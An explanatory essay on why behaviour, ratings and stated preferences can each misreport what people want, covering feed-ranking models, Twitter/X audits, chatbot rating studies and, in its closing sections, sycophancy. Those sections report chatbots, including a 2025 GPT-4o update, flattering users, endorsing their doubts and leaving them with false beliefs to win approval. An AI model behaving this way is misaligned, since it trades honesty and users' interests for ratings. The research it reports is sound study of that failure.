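The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no settled preference until they are asked for one, and that the preference they then construct depends on how they are asked. Part of the evidence came from experiments in which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of gambles. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports that participants chose one gamble but then put prices on the two that implied they preferred the other.

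Infante and colleagues describe a similar result with coffee mugs. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Their median valuation was $7.12. Other students chose between a mug and various sums of money, and their median valuation was $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with cash. Such a large difference is hard to defend, but the experiment doesn't show which valuation was the mistake.

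People's choices between familiar options are not always stable either. In a study by Read and van Leeuwen, workers picked a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them would have been hungrier.

If a person has no settled preference, asking her and observing her each produce an answer, but she had no earlier preference that either answer could get wrong. People do have some settled preferences, though. Someone with a nut allergy wanted to avoid peanuts before the waiter asked, and Alice's long record of choosing cake suggests that she really likes it. Slovic's view is more plausible for questions people have rarely considered, such as how much fluency they would give up for a more factual chatbot.

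### Looking beyond preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, agree that people construct their preferences and want AI researchers to study what people construct them from. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. People's reasons usually involve richer concepts, such as health, beauty or honesty, which both describe a thing and evaluate it.

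Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision, such as Alice's choice of lunch, in three stages. Alice first evaluates each option separately by her various standards, such as taste and health. She then weighs these evaluations against each other, in a way that may depend on the occasion, and finally decides what to eat. A system that has learned only that Alice prefers cake to toast has little basis for recommending a dish in a restaurant that serves neither. If it has learned how she judges taste and health, it can suggest something sensible.

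The weighing can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may not think that either option is better or that they are equally good. An ordinary reward function cannot represent this, because it must score the two options equally or score one higher.

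Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers should hold a general-purpose assistant to the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. They reject satisfying preferences as the goal because preferences change and conflict. Under their approach, the assistant should do what a good tutor or a good reference service would do for the student at eleven at night. The tutor might work through a similar problem with her, while the reference service might simply give the answer.

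The proposal could help when the student has no answer, but it could also lead an assistant to overrule a user who knows what she wants. A good assistant would presumably try to find out whether the user knows, so it would still have to interpret what users say and do.

### Error, conflict or neither

Krasheninnikov and colleagues assume that at least one of Alice's two signals must be misleading. That follows if she has a single settled reward function, but on some of these views she doesn't have one.

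| View of what Alice wants | What it means if she asks for toast and eats cake |
|---|---|
| What she chooses | Her statement is an error. |
| What she sincerely says | Her behaviour is misleading, unless she was insincere. |
| What she would want on reflection | At least one signal is an error, unless reflection would leave the question open. |
| The desire she endorses | She is in conflict with herself if she eats the cake against her own wishes. If she only wanted to impress her friends, her statement is an error. |
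| How lunch feels | Either signal could be an error, or both, because she may not know which lunch would feel better. |
| What is good for her | Either signal could be an error, or both, because she may not know or care what is good for her. |
| A preference she constructs when asked or when choosing | Neither signal is an error, and she need not be in conflict. |
| Several values that she cannot always compare | Her values conflict, and neither signal need be an error. |

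An assistant should respond differently in each case. If one signal is an error, more evidence may show which one, and the assistant can then give it less weight. If Alice is in conflict with herself, more evidence will only confirm that she wants both things. The assistant can instead ask which desire she would like help with, preferably at a time when she isn't yet hungry. If she has no settled preference, her answer may change each time the assistant asks, and no answer will be more accurate than another. The developer then partly determines what she wants by deciding how and when the assistant asks.

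## How behaviour can misreport preference

A person may know how she wants to spend her evening and still spend it differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, when she is hoping he will put it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, he would probably have been right to refill it.

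They turned this story into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through a feed. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy. It makes them unhappy only when it misunderstands their behaviour, so the problem would remain even if platforms had no interest in profit.

### Two selves and one feed

The user sees a series of items, such as short videos, and two selves decide when she stops. The impulsive self reacts only to the latest item. The reflective self thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

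- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while the user is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever she would otherwise do in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that she is still interested in seeing more.
- *p* is the probability that an item pulls her on to the next one by impulse, whether or not she is still interested. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

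A session has two phases. While the user is interested, she gets *v* from each item and gives up *W*, for a net gain of *v* − *W*. She stays interested after each item with probability *q*, so this phase lasts an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items, or five if *q* is 0.8.

Once she has lost interest, further items are worth nothing to her, but she can leave only when an item fails to pull her on to the next. This second phase lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each one costs her *W*. Adding the two phases together gives:

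Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

These formulas hold only while the user still chooses to visit. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows how sessions turn out on average. If it expects a loss, the user stays away, and both her utility and her session length are zero.

The table shows what happens when *W* = 1 and *v* = 2.

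| Continued interest (*q*) | Pull to one more item (*p*) | Expected utility | Expected session length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5/6 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.8 | More than 5/6 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |
| 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

A session length of 9 can mean a utility of either 1 or 9. Suppose the platform starts with the feed in the top row and wants to improve it. It could choose videos that are harder to stop watching, which would lower the user's utility from 5 to 1, or videos that interest her for longer, which would raise it to 9. If the platform tested both changes on groups of users and measured session length, they would look equally successful.

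Recording every session instead of the average would not solve this, because *p* and *q* affect session length in the same way. If *v* is 4, a user with *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.5 has a utility of 14. Swapping the two probabilities lowers her utility to 2 but leaves short and long sessions exactly as common as before.

If a platform kept making its videos more moreish, sessions would lengthen from 5 items to 10, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only *p*, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a utility of zero. They suggest that this could explain why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

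Making videos more moreish can still benefit the user if it also makes them more valuable. Suppose *v* rises with *p*, so that *v* = 2 + *p*, while *q* stays at 0.8. The user's utility then rises from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, when *p* is about 0.55 and sessions average 6.2 items. If the platform keeps increasing *p*, sessions lengthen to an average of 14.5 items, but her utility falls to zero. Engagement and utility therefore rise together only until *p* reaches about 0.55.

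Engagement can also mislead when the user has no impulsive self. Somebody who wants to repair a tap might learn how from five good videos, each with a *v* of 2, and get a utility of 5. If the platform spread the same lesson over ten videos with a *v* of 1.3, her utility would be only 3. She would be acting sensibly at every step, but the platform would record her watching twice as many videos.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a platform can safely maximise engagement if none of its content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether this is true, the platform could ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the third row of the table, for example, the user wanted to see five items and saw nine. The platform could also insert a suggested break into the feed. A user who is still interested will probably carry on, while one who is only hooked gets a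 chance to leave. But the platform has to assume that breaks work this way, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot learn this from behavioural data alone.

### Why more observation is not enough

The two-selves model starts from an assumption about whose preferences count and a description of how impulse interferes with them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system cannot learn both from behaviour, however long it watches somebody.

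Suppose we describe a person using a reward function and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and weaknesses. The planner does the job of an observation model. Even in the easiest case, where the system already knows what the person would do in every situation, it still has to divide this behaviour into what she wants and how she goes about getting it. Any reward function will fit the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

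Suppose Alice always eats cake at lunch when she could have toast. She may want cake and be good at getting what she wants, or she may want toast and give in to temptation. She may want nothing in particular and eat cake mechanically, or even detest cake and always choose what she wants least. All four explanations fit every lunch she has eaten and every lunch she will ever eat. Anyone who knows people will dismiss the last one, but only because of what they already believe about people, since her lunches provide no evidence against it.

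Armstrong and Mindermann give a less far-fetched example from poker. A player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think her cards are probably better. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that his cards are better. In that hand the two wants are opposites, but both lead her to call. Watching her play when she knows her opponent's cards would help show which she wants, but only if we assume she is then trying to get what she wants.

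Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation that fits must reproduce everything the person does, so its program can't be much shorter than one that only generates her behaviour. "She wants to do whatever she does" adds very little to that program, so it is one of the simplest explanations.

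A sensible explanation needs more detail, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it applies. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann only argue informally that sensible explanations are more complex, since nobody has a precise definition of "sensible". They do prove that simplicity can't rule out a complete reversal. With a few extra symbols, a programmer could turn the correct explanation into one in which the person wants the opposite of everything she really wants and reliably fails to get it.

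The same proof applies if the record includes what the person says, because answering a question is also behaviour. Asking Alice about lunch helps a system only if it assumes her answers are related to what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences from behaviour requires a "normative assumption", an assumption about what people want, or how they fall short of it, that observation alone can't supply. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people constantly judge when others are acting against their own wishes. These judgements often agree, so people must already share some assumptions of this kind.

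Many researchers assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they usually choose the better option and their mistakes are random. This rules out the Alice who detests cake, but it doesn't help with the Alice who gives in to temptation, because her mistakes all go in the same direction. Each slice she eats would make the system more confident that she wants cake.

### An assumption about temptation

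*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) models each item as having an enrichment, which is its real value to the user, and a temptation, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it afterwards. The paper assumes that she gives more weight to enrichment when she rates than when she chooses, which could make it possible to separate what she wants from what tempts her.

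Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a cat video has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 9. When the user chooses, she gives enrichment a quarter of the weight and temptation three-quarters, so the documentary scores 3.5 and the cat video 7.5. When she rates, the weights are reversed, so the documentary scores 6.5 and the cat video 4.5. She therefore watches the cat video but would rate the documentary higher.

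A system that knew these weights could work backwards from the documentary's two scores, 3.5 and 6.5, to its enrichment of 8 and temptation of 2. If it had the weights the wrong way round, it would get an enrichment of 2 and a temptation of 8, and conclude that the documentary was the guilty pleasure. The result therefore depends on the assumption about which weight is larger, and that assumption cannot be checked from the scores alone.

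Anwar and colleagues justify their assumption by saying that people usually think more carefully when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. They ran simulations in which the assumption was true by design. They also used real film ratings from MovieLens, but they had to simulate the choices and assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings. The results show that the method can work if people behave as the model describes.

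The model also includes what else the user could be doing. One of the three researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched four months later. The same researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight. A system that inferred a new taste for long historical films would have been wrong, because the researcher just had less else to do on the plane.

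### What Twitter's ranking favoured

These models show that engagement could be a poor guide to what people want, but not how often it is. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting whether each user would engage with them, for example by replying or lingering for at least two minutes.

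In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets from their personalised timeline and hid them from view. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The latest tweets provided a comparison, since an angry timeline can partly reflect a user's own choice to follow angry people.

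The table gives the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much an outcome varies from tweet to tweet. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.5 SD moderate.

| Outcome | Personalised timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
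| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, users said they wanted the personalised tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones. Their use of the site suggested a much stronger preference for personalisation. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a long-running Twitter experiment in which users with a chronological timeline saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

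Milli and colleagues then asked what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. They selected the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so that person had judged. These contained less anger and hostility than the personalised timeline, and left readers feeling happier. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers also saw fewer tweets from people they disagreed with.

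This side effect may be partly due to the small selection. There were only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side. The side effect was also avoidable. When the researchers broke ties between tweets a user wanted equally by choosing the less hostile ones, they reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

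The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Judging twenty tweets in a survey is also not much like scrolling through a timeline. More importantly, the audit compared users' statements with Twitter's ranking rather than with their clicks. A tweet could have ranked high because Twitter wrongly predicted that the user would engage with it.

### Likes, replies and arguments

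A later study of X recorded what users did as well as what they saw. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. They then measured how closely the users' values matched those in the posts on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

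Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts X promoted from among these tended to conflict with their values, at −0.15. X's ranking learns from engagement, so the researchers checked whether users had been engaging with posts that conflicted with their values. They mostly had not. Reposts scored 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, and likes scored 0.25 and 0.22. Replies were the exception, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans.

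People often reply to a post because they disagree with it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users argue with posts they dislike, and that X then shows them more posts to argue with. They haven't tested this experimentally, and their figures for users' own engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people. If they are right, much of the problem is that the ranking treats an argumentative reply as a request for similar posts, and a better observation model could correct this without asking users anything.

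### When young adults design a feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared quick reactions with slower choices by the same people. They gave American social media users aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react naturally. The participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts from the same categories, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but hadn't engaged with those sources significantly more often while scrolling.

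The researchers then asked participants to design a feed for one of three fictional people: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. Participants chose and ranked posts from a set of fifteen, explained their decisions, and then compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds were less like the engagement feed than randomly ordered feeds were, by a moderately large margin (−0.67 SD). Participants also put more trustworthy sources near the top.

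These results can't show how common such gaps are, because the analysis covers only 20 people and the researchers excluded four others whose coins and clicks did not conflict. The tasks also encouraged a gap, since participants had to react instinctively in one and think about an ideal in the other. The engagement feed reflected what Facebook users in general had clicked on, which may differ from what these 20 people would have clicked on.

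The study is more useful for showing what people do when they have time to consider a feed as a whole. Participants weighed accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. Their feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas ranking by users' statements in the Twitter audit had reduced that mix. But users in the Twitter audit said which tweets they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked people what somebody else's feed should contain. A person can think that young conservatives ought to read liberal news and still prefer not to see tweets from her own political opponents.

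One participant described receiving a flood of posts about a conspiracy theory after liking a single post about it. The like may have been sincere, but the feed treated approval of one post as a request for many more.

### The case for behaviour

Behaviour can still be useful evidence of preference. Statements may not predict what people will do, and people in a survey may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Behaviour is harder to fake because it takes more time and effort. Ben, who says he wants literary novels but mostly finishes thrillers, needs only a few seconds to claim that he loves Proust. He would have to spend weeks reading to create a convincing history, and an assistant could reasonably treat that much reading as evidence of interest.

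This argument is strongest when people notice what they are giving up before they choose, as they do when they buy a book. It is weaker for a feed, where the user gives up a few seconds at a time. In the two-selves model, the user keeps watching videos after losing interest, even though each one leaves her worse off. Behaviour is also easier to fake for someone trying to influence a ranking. Cunningham and colleagues warn that people can game engagement, and that a small number of very active users often produce most of it.

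A better defence is that some behaviour takes longer and involves more thought. In the two-selves model, impulse can keep a user in the app, but only the reflective self can decide to open it. In the earlier example of two feeds with nine-item sessions, the user visits both when *W* is 1. If she has something slightly better to do one evening, so that *W* is 1.2, her expected utility from the moreish feed is −0.8 and she stays away, but the more interesting feed would still give her 7.2. Over many evenings she would return to the interesting feed more often, and the platform could tell the two apart.

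In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) apply this idea by modelling when users return to a platform. They treat return visits as better evidence of what users value than likes or watch time.

Cunningham and colleagues give evidence from industry that users' short-term and long-term responses to a ranking change can go in opposite directions. Their paper came out of a workshop with 18 participants, some from seven large platforms. When YouTube ranked videos it considered trashy or tabloid-like lower, viewers watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than viewers whose rankings had not changed. Facebook did the reverse, removing several quality measures, including its penalty for clickbait, from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were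 less active than other users.

In both cases, a company that stopped measuring after a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Measuring behaviour for longer corrected it, without anyone asking users what they wanted. Workshop participants also reported that some actions within a session predict better than others whether people will keep using a platform. Long comments are more informative than short ones, and bookmarking a post or following its author is particularly informative. These actions take more effort or show a clearer intention than a click.

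Slow signals sometimes agree with quick ones. Several platforms told the workshop that users with chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and that the difference lasted for months or years. If people return to what they value, this suggests that ranking by engagement serves them better than not ranking at all. The platforms' usual rankings also included measures of quality, so the result can't be attributed to engagement alone. Even so, it fits the Twitter audit, in which users slightly preferred the personalised tweets overall and objected mainly to the political ones.

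Whether returning is a considered choice depends on the person. Somebody who opens an app every time she waits for a lift may never think about whether she wants to. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a similar case, in which people start watching a platform's videos because friends share them elsewhere, without having decided to visit. Others return because their friends use the platform, even if they dislike the feed. Somebody can also choose a subscription carefully and still have it a year later because she has forgotten about it, much as employees stay in their company's default pension plan.

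Slow signals are also hard to trace to a cause. A user who comes back tomorrow may have seen two hundred posts today, and her return doesn't show which of them she valued. Platforms try to find out by giving large groups of users different feeds and comparing the groups for months, but Cunningham and colleagues say it is still difficult to estimate how much weight to give each kind of engagement. These experiments also measure averages, so a chain of cafés might learn after two years that customers come back more often when toast is at the front of the counter, without learning whether this was true of Alice.

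## How statements and ratings can misreport preference

A café that can't tell from its sales what Alice wants could ask her, but her answers can mislead it too. She may say that healthy food matters most to her, then give her highest scores to meals that come with chips. Or she may give the cake five stars while eating it and regret it an hour later. Chatbot developers face both problems. Users' stated priorities often fail to predict which answers they rate highly, and users sometimes give high ratings to answers they would not endorse if they were well informed and had time to think.

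### What people said and what they rewarded

In PRISM, participants stated their priorities before rating any answers, so researchers can compare each person's stated priorities with their ratings. The participants were crowdworkers living in dozens of countries who took part in late 2023. Each held up to seven conversations, some on any topic they liked and others about their values or a controversial issue. Chen and colleagues analysed the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 answers from 21 chatbot models.

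The stated priorities are hard to use directly because participants rated nearly everything as important. On a scale from 0 to 100, helpfulness averaged 90, factuality 89 and fluency 87. Chen and colleagues therefore used relative priorities, meaning how far each quality's score was above or below the participant's own average. They had to leave out 33 people who gave all seven qualities in the analysis the same score.

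To measure the answers, they wrote a rule for each quality in the survey that a computer could apply to the text. As a proxy for factuality, for example, the computer counted numbers and capitalised words. They also measured five features that the survey didn't mention, including length. They compared answers to the same message and estimated how much each feature changed the score, allowing for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen.

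The table shows some of the results. Each figure is the change in score, out of 100, when a feature increases by one standard deviation among answers to the same message.

| Feature of the answer | Quality in the survey that it stood for | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | +5.56 |
| Similarity in meaning to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | +1.93 |
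| Absence of defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, although nobody had asked participants whether they liked long answers. They may have been right to reward it, because PRISM limited how long answers could be and half of those in the analysis had 57 words or fewer, so a longer answer may have been more complete. The effect was smaller, at 1.84 points, later in the conversations, when participants compared two answers from the same model.

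Chen and colleagues next tested whether people who cared more about a quality gave more points for it. They found almost no sign of this. When a quality was one standard deviation higher in a participant's priorities, the matching text feature earned an average of 0.09 more points. The standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.08, so the true effect could easily be zero.

### Poor self-knowledge or poor measurement?

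One explanation is that people don't know what they reward. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little access to the causes of their own judgements, and explain them with plausible theories about what should have mattered. Because rewarding facts seems sensible, a participant might believe she does it. Others may have had no settled view of how much they valued accuracy until they answered the survey.

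But the computer's rules may have measured the wrong thing. Suppose a participant who values accuracy asks how long to boil an egg. One answer correctly gives about six minutes for a soft yolk, while another quotes three French chefs and gets all their timings wrong. The second answer has more names and numbers, so the rules score it as more factual. When she prefers the first, she appears not to care about facts.

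To check this, Chen and colleagues replaced the computer's counts with other people's impressions. After each conversation, PRISM participants had judged their favourite answer on qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. The researchers used half of the participants' impressions to build a profile of each model, and tested the profiles on the other half. This time, people who cared more about factuality did give relatively higher scores to models that other people had found factual. The average effect across the qualities was 0.93 points, compared with 0.08 for the text features in the same analysis.

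A general liking for good models can't explain this result, because the average effect disappeared (−0.06) when the researchers mismatched the qualities, for instance by pairing a priority for creativity with a model's reputation for safety.

Even so, 0.93 is small, given that a participant's scores for competing answers typically differed by about 50 points from best to worst. The comparison is also not quite fair to the text features. A profile averages many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise, and it describes a model as a whole instead of the particular answer on the screen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap between statements and ratings depends partly on how researchers measure the qualities people name, but they don't rule out that poor self-knowledge also contributes.

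The reasons participants gave for their choices suggest how both could be true. PRISM asked them how much each quality had mattered when they chose their favourite answer. Their reasons closely followed their impressions of the answer but had little to do with features a computer could measure, such as length. Yet longer answers struck participants as more factual and informative, so somebody who says "I chose this one because it was informative" may be describing her impression correctly without realising that the answer's length helped to create it.

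If a developer fits a reward function to her ratings, the function may learn to reward extra words, although she wants information. The developer would not see this problem in her stated reason, because it doesn't mention length.

### Requests for shorter answers

Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to search participants' comments on the conversations, and found that 7% of participants had asked for shorter answers at least once and 24% had asked for longer ones.

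Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. According to the fitted model, length would add about 6 points less to ratings from someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation than to ratings from someone who made no such requests, which is enough to cancel its usual advantage. The pattern was weaker but still clear when the researchers used only comments from earlier conversations. Knowing participants' relative priorities for qualities such as factuality and creativity added nothing detectable.

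A preference for "shorter" answers is easier to use than one for "informative" answers because participants can recognise length and a computer can measure it. A settings page that asks "How long should answers usually be?" may therefore be more useful than one that asks how much the user values conciseness.

The search rules found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found, and about a quarter of the comments they flagged were not requests. Comments also depend on what people have just read, so a participant who happened to get wordy models would have had more reason to complain. Requests showed no detectable connection with ratings in the same conversation, where one might expect the closest match.

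### Predicting one person's choices

Personal information would be useful to a developer if it predicted which answer a user would prefer, even without explaining why her statements and ratings differ. Chen and colleagues tested this on pairs of answers to which a participant had given different scores. A model with no information about the individual picked the higher-scoring answer 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful personal information, the participant's comments in other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. The researchers made twelve comparisons of this kind, so even that gain may be due to chance. Stated priorities produced no detectable improvement. Replacing the general model with a better one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

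The average weight on length was 0.23, but participants' stable weights varied, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would rate longer answers lower.

These people are hard to identify. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights twice, from two random halves of that person's conversations, the two estimates were almost uncorrelated. Their simulations showed that this would happen even if the differences between people were real. PRISM-X also found only marginal gains from training on individuals' ratings.

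*When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) points out that a personalised model can do better than a general one only to the extent that people disagree with one another and each person is consistent. If everybody prefers the same answer, a general model can learn it.

*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 60 readers about their reading habits and tastes, then asked each to choose one extract from each of 100 pairs taken from stories, novels and poems. Readers who saw the same pairs agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. A model trained on a single reader's choices correctly predicted 75.8% of that reader's remaining choices, while the best model that used survey answers predicted only about 63%. The researchers concluded that stated preferences had limited use.

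The 75.8% figure is too high because the researchers tested each model on only ten choices at a time, checked it at ten points during training and kept the best result. If someone guessed at random on ten choices and repeated this ten times, their best score would average about 74%. Successive versions of a model resemble one another more than separate guesses do, so keeping the best result probably inflated the model's score less than it would inflate the guesser's. A simpler method without this flaw was about 62% accurate when it used a reader's own choices, which is no better than the model that used the survey.

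The model that used the survey started from a taste common to all the readers, so the survey answers may have contributed little to the model's 63%.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have missed what mattered, that 60 people may be too few, or that readers' stated preferences may contradict their choices. The questions do seem a poor match for the extracts. The survey asked how much readers cared about gripping plots and rich characters, but each extract was a random passage of about 150 words. Ben could sincerely value a gripping plot and still be unable to tell which of two half-page extracts came from the book with one.

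### How approval rewards flattery

Even if a developer solved all these problems and built a reward function that predicted every rating perfectly, a chatbot trained with it would learn to give answers that people approve of when they read them. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than is warranted.

Ratings can favour flattery even when raters value truth more. For example, raters might add three points to an answer when they can see that it is correct, and one point when it agrees with them. If they can check only one answer in four, being correct adds 0.75 points on average, so a chatbot that has to choose between correcting a user and agreeing with her will score better by agreeing. Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores higher, so a slight bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

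AI researchers knew about the problem before it became public. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, studied chatbots that gave answers users would rate highly instead of true ones. It is now a standard reference for the warning that learning from human feedback can encourage such sycophancy.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had started to endorse users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

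OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

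It is unclear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company presented its explanation as an early assessment.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company sided with the users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In such trials OpenAI looks at how people use the model as well as how they rate it, so adding behavioural signals to the ratings did not prevent the mistake. The company said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

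### Advice that feels good

OpenAI could not see what would have happened without the thumbs data, but researchers can assign people to a chatbot that flatters them or one that doesn't, then compare the ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version tended to take the user's side, about as often as commercial models do, and the other did not.

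After eight rounds of conversation, people who had used the sycophantic version were more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A separate experiment, in which 804 people read about invented conflicts, showed the same pattern, with larger effects on their judgement. The version published in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in all.

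Participants may not have noticed the flattery. Fortune (2026) reports that they rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers as about equally objective. A developer who asked users to rate objectivity as well as quality would therefore not have detected the flattery from those ratings.

The experiments don't directly show that people would reject the flattering answers on reflection, because nobody asked them later. Some participants may have been in the right and had no reason to apologise. But the researchers drew the invented conflicts from Reddit cases in which other users had agreed that the writer was at fault. It is hard to see why someone who wanted an honest second opinion would endorse being told they were in the right.

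### Approval and regret in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, comes closer to comparing approval with later regret. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude. Commonly, a user asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the reply word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was severe.

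The researchers then used a model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations overall.

When the conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened, approval fell below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted judgements that were not really theirs. Some who had sent messages that Claude wrote said things like "it wasn't me". But approval stayed above average if users had come to believe something false.

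The method partly explains the fall in approval. The researchers could often tell that someone had acted against their values only because the person expressed regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The high approval from people with false beliefs is more informative. Most of them gave no sign of knowing that anything was wrong, and they could not rate an answer lower for a mistake they had not noticed.

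Anthropic warns that the people who rate conversations, and the conversations they rate, may not be typical. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious one. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may really want to defer to the AI. For example, a person who can't face writing a break-up message might still be glad a year later that Claude wrote it for her.

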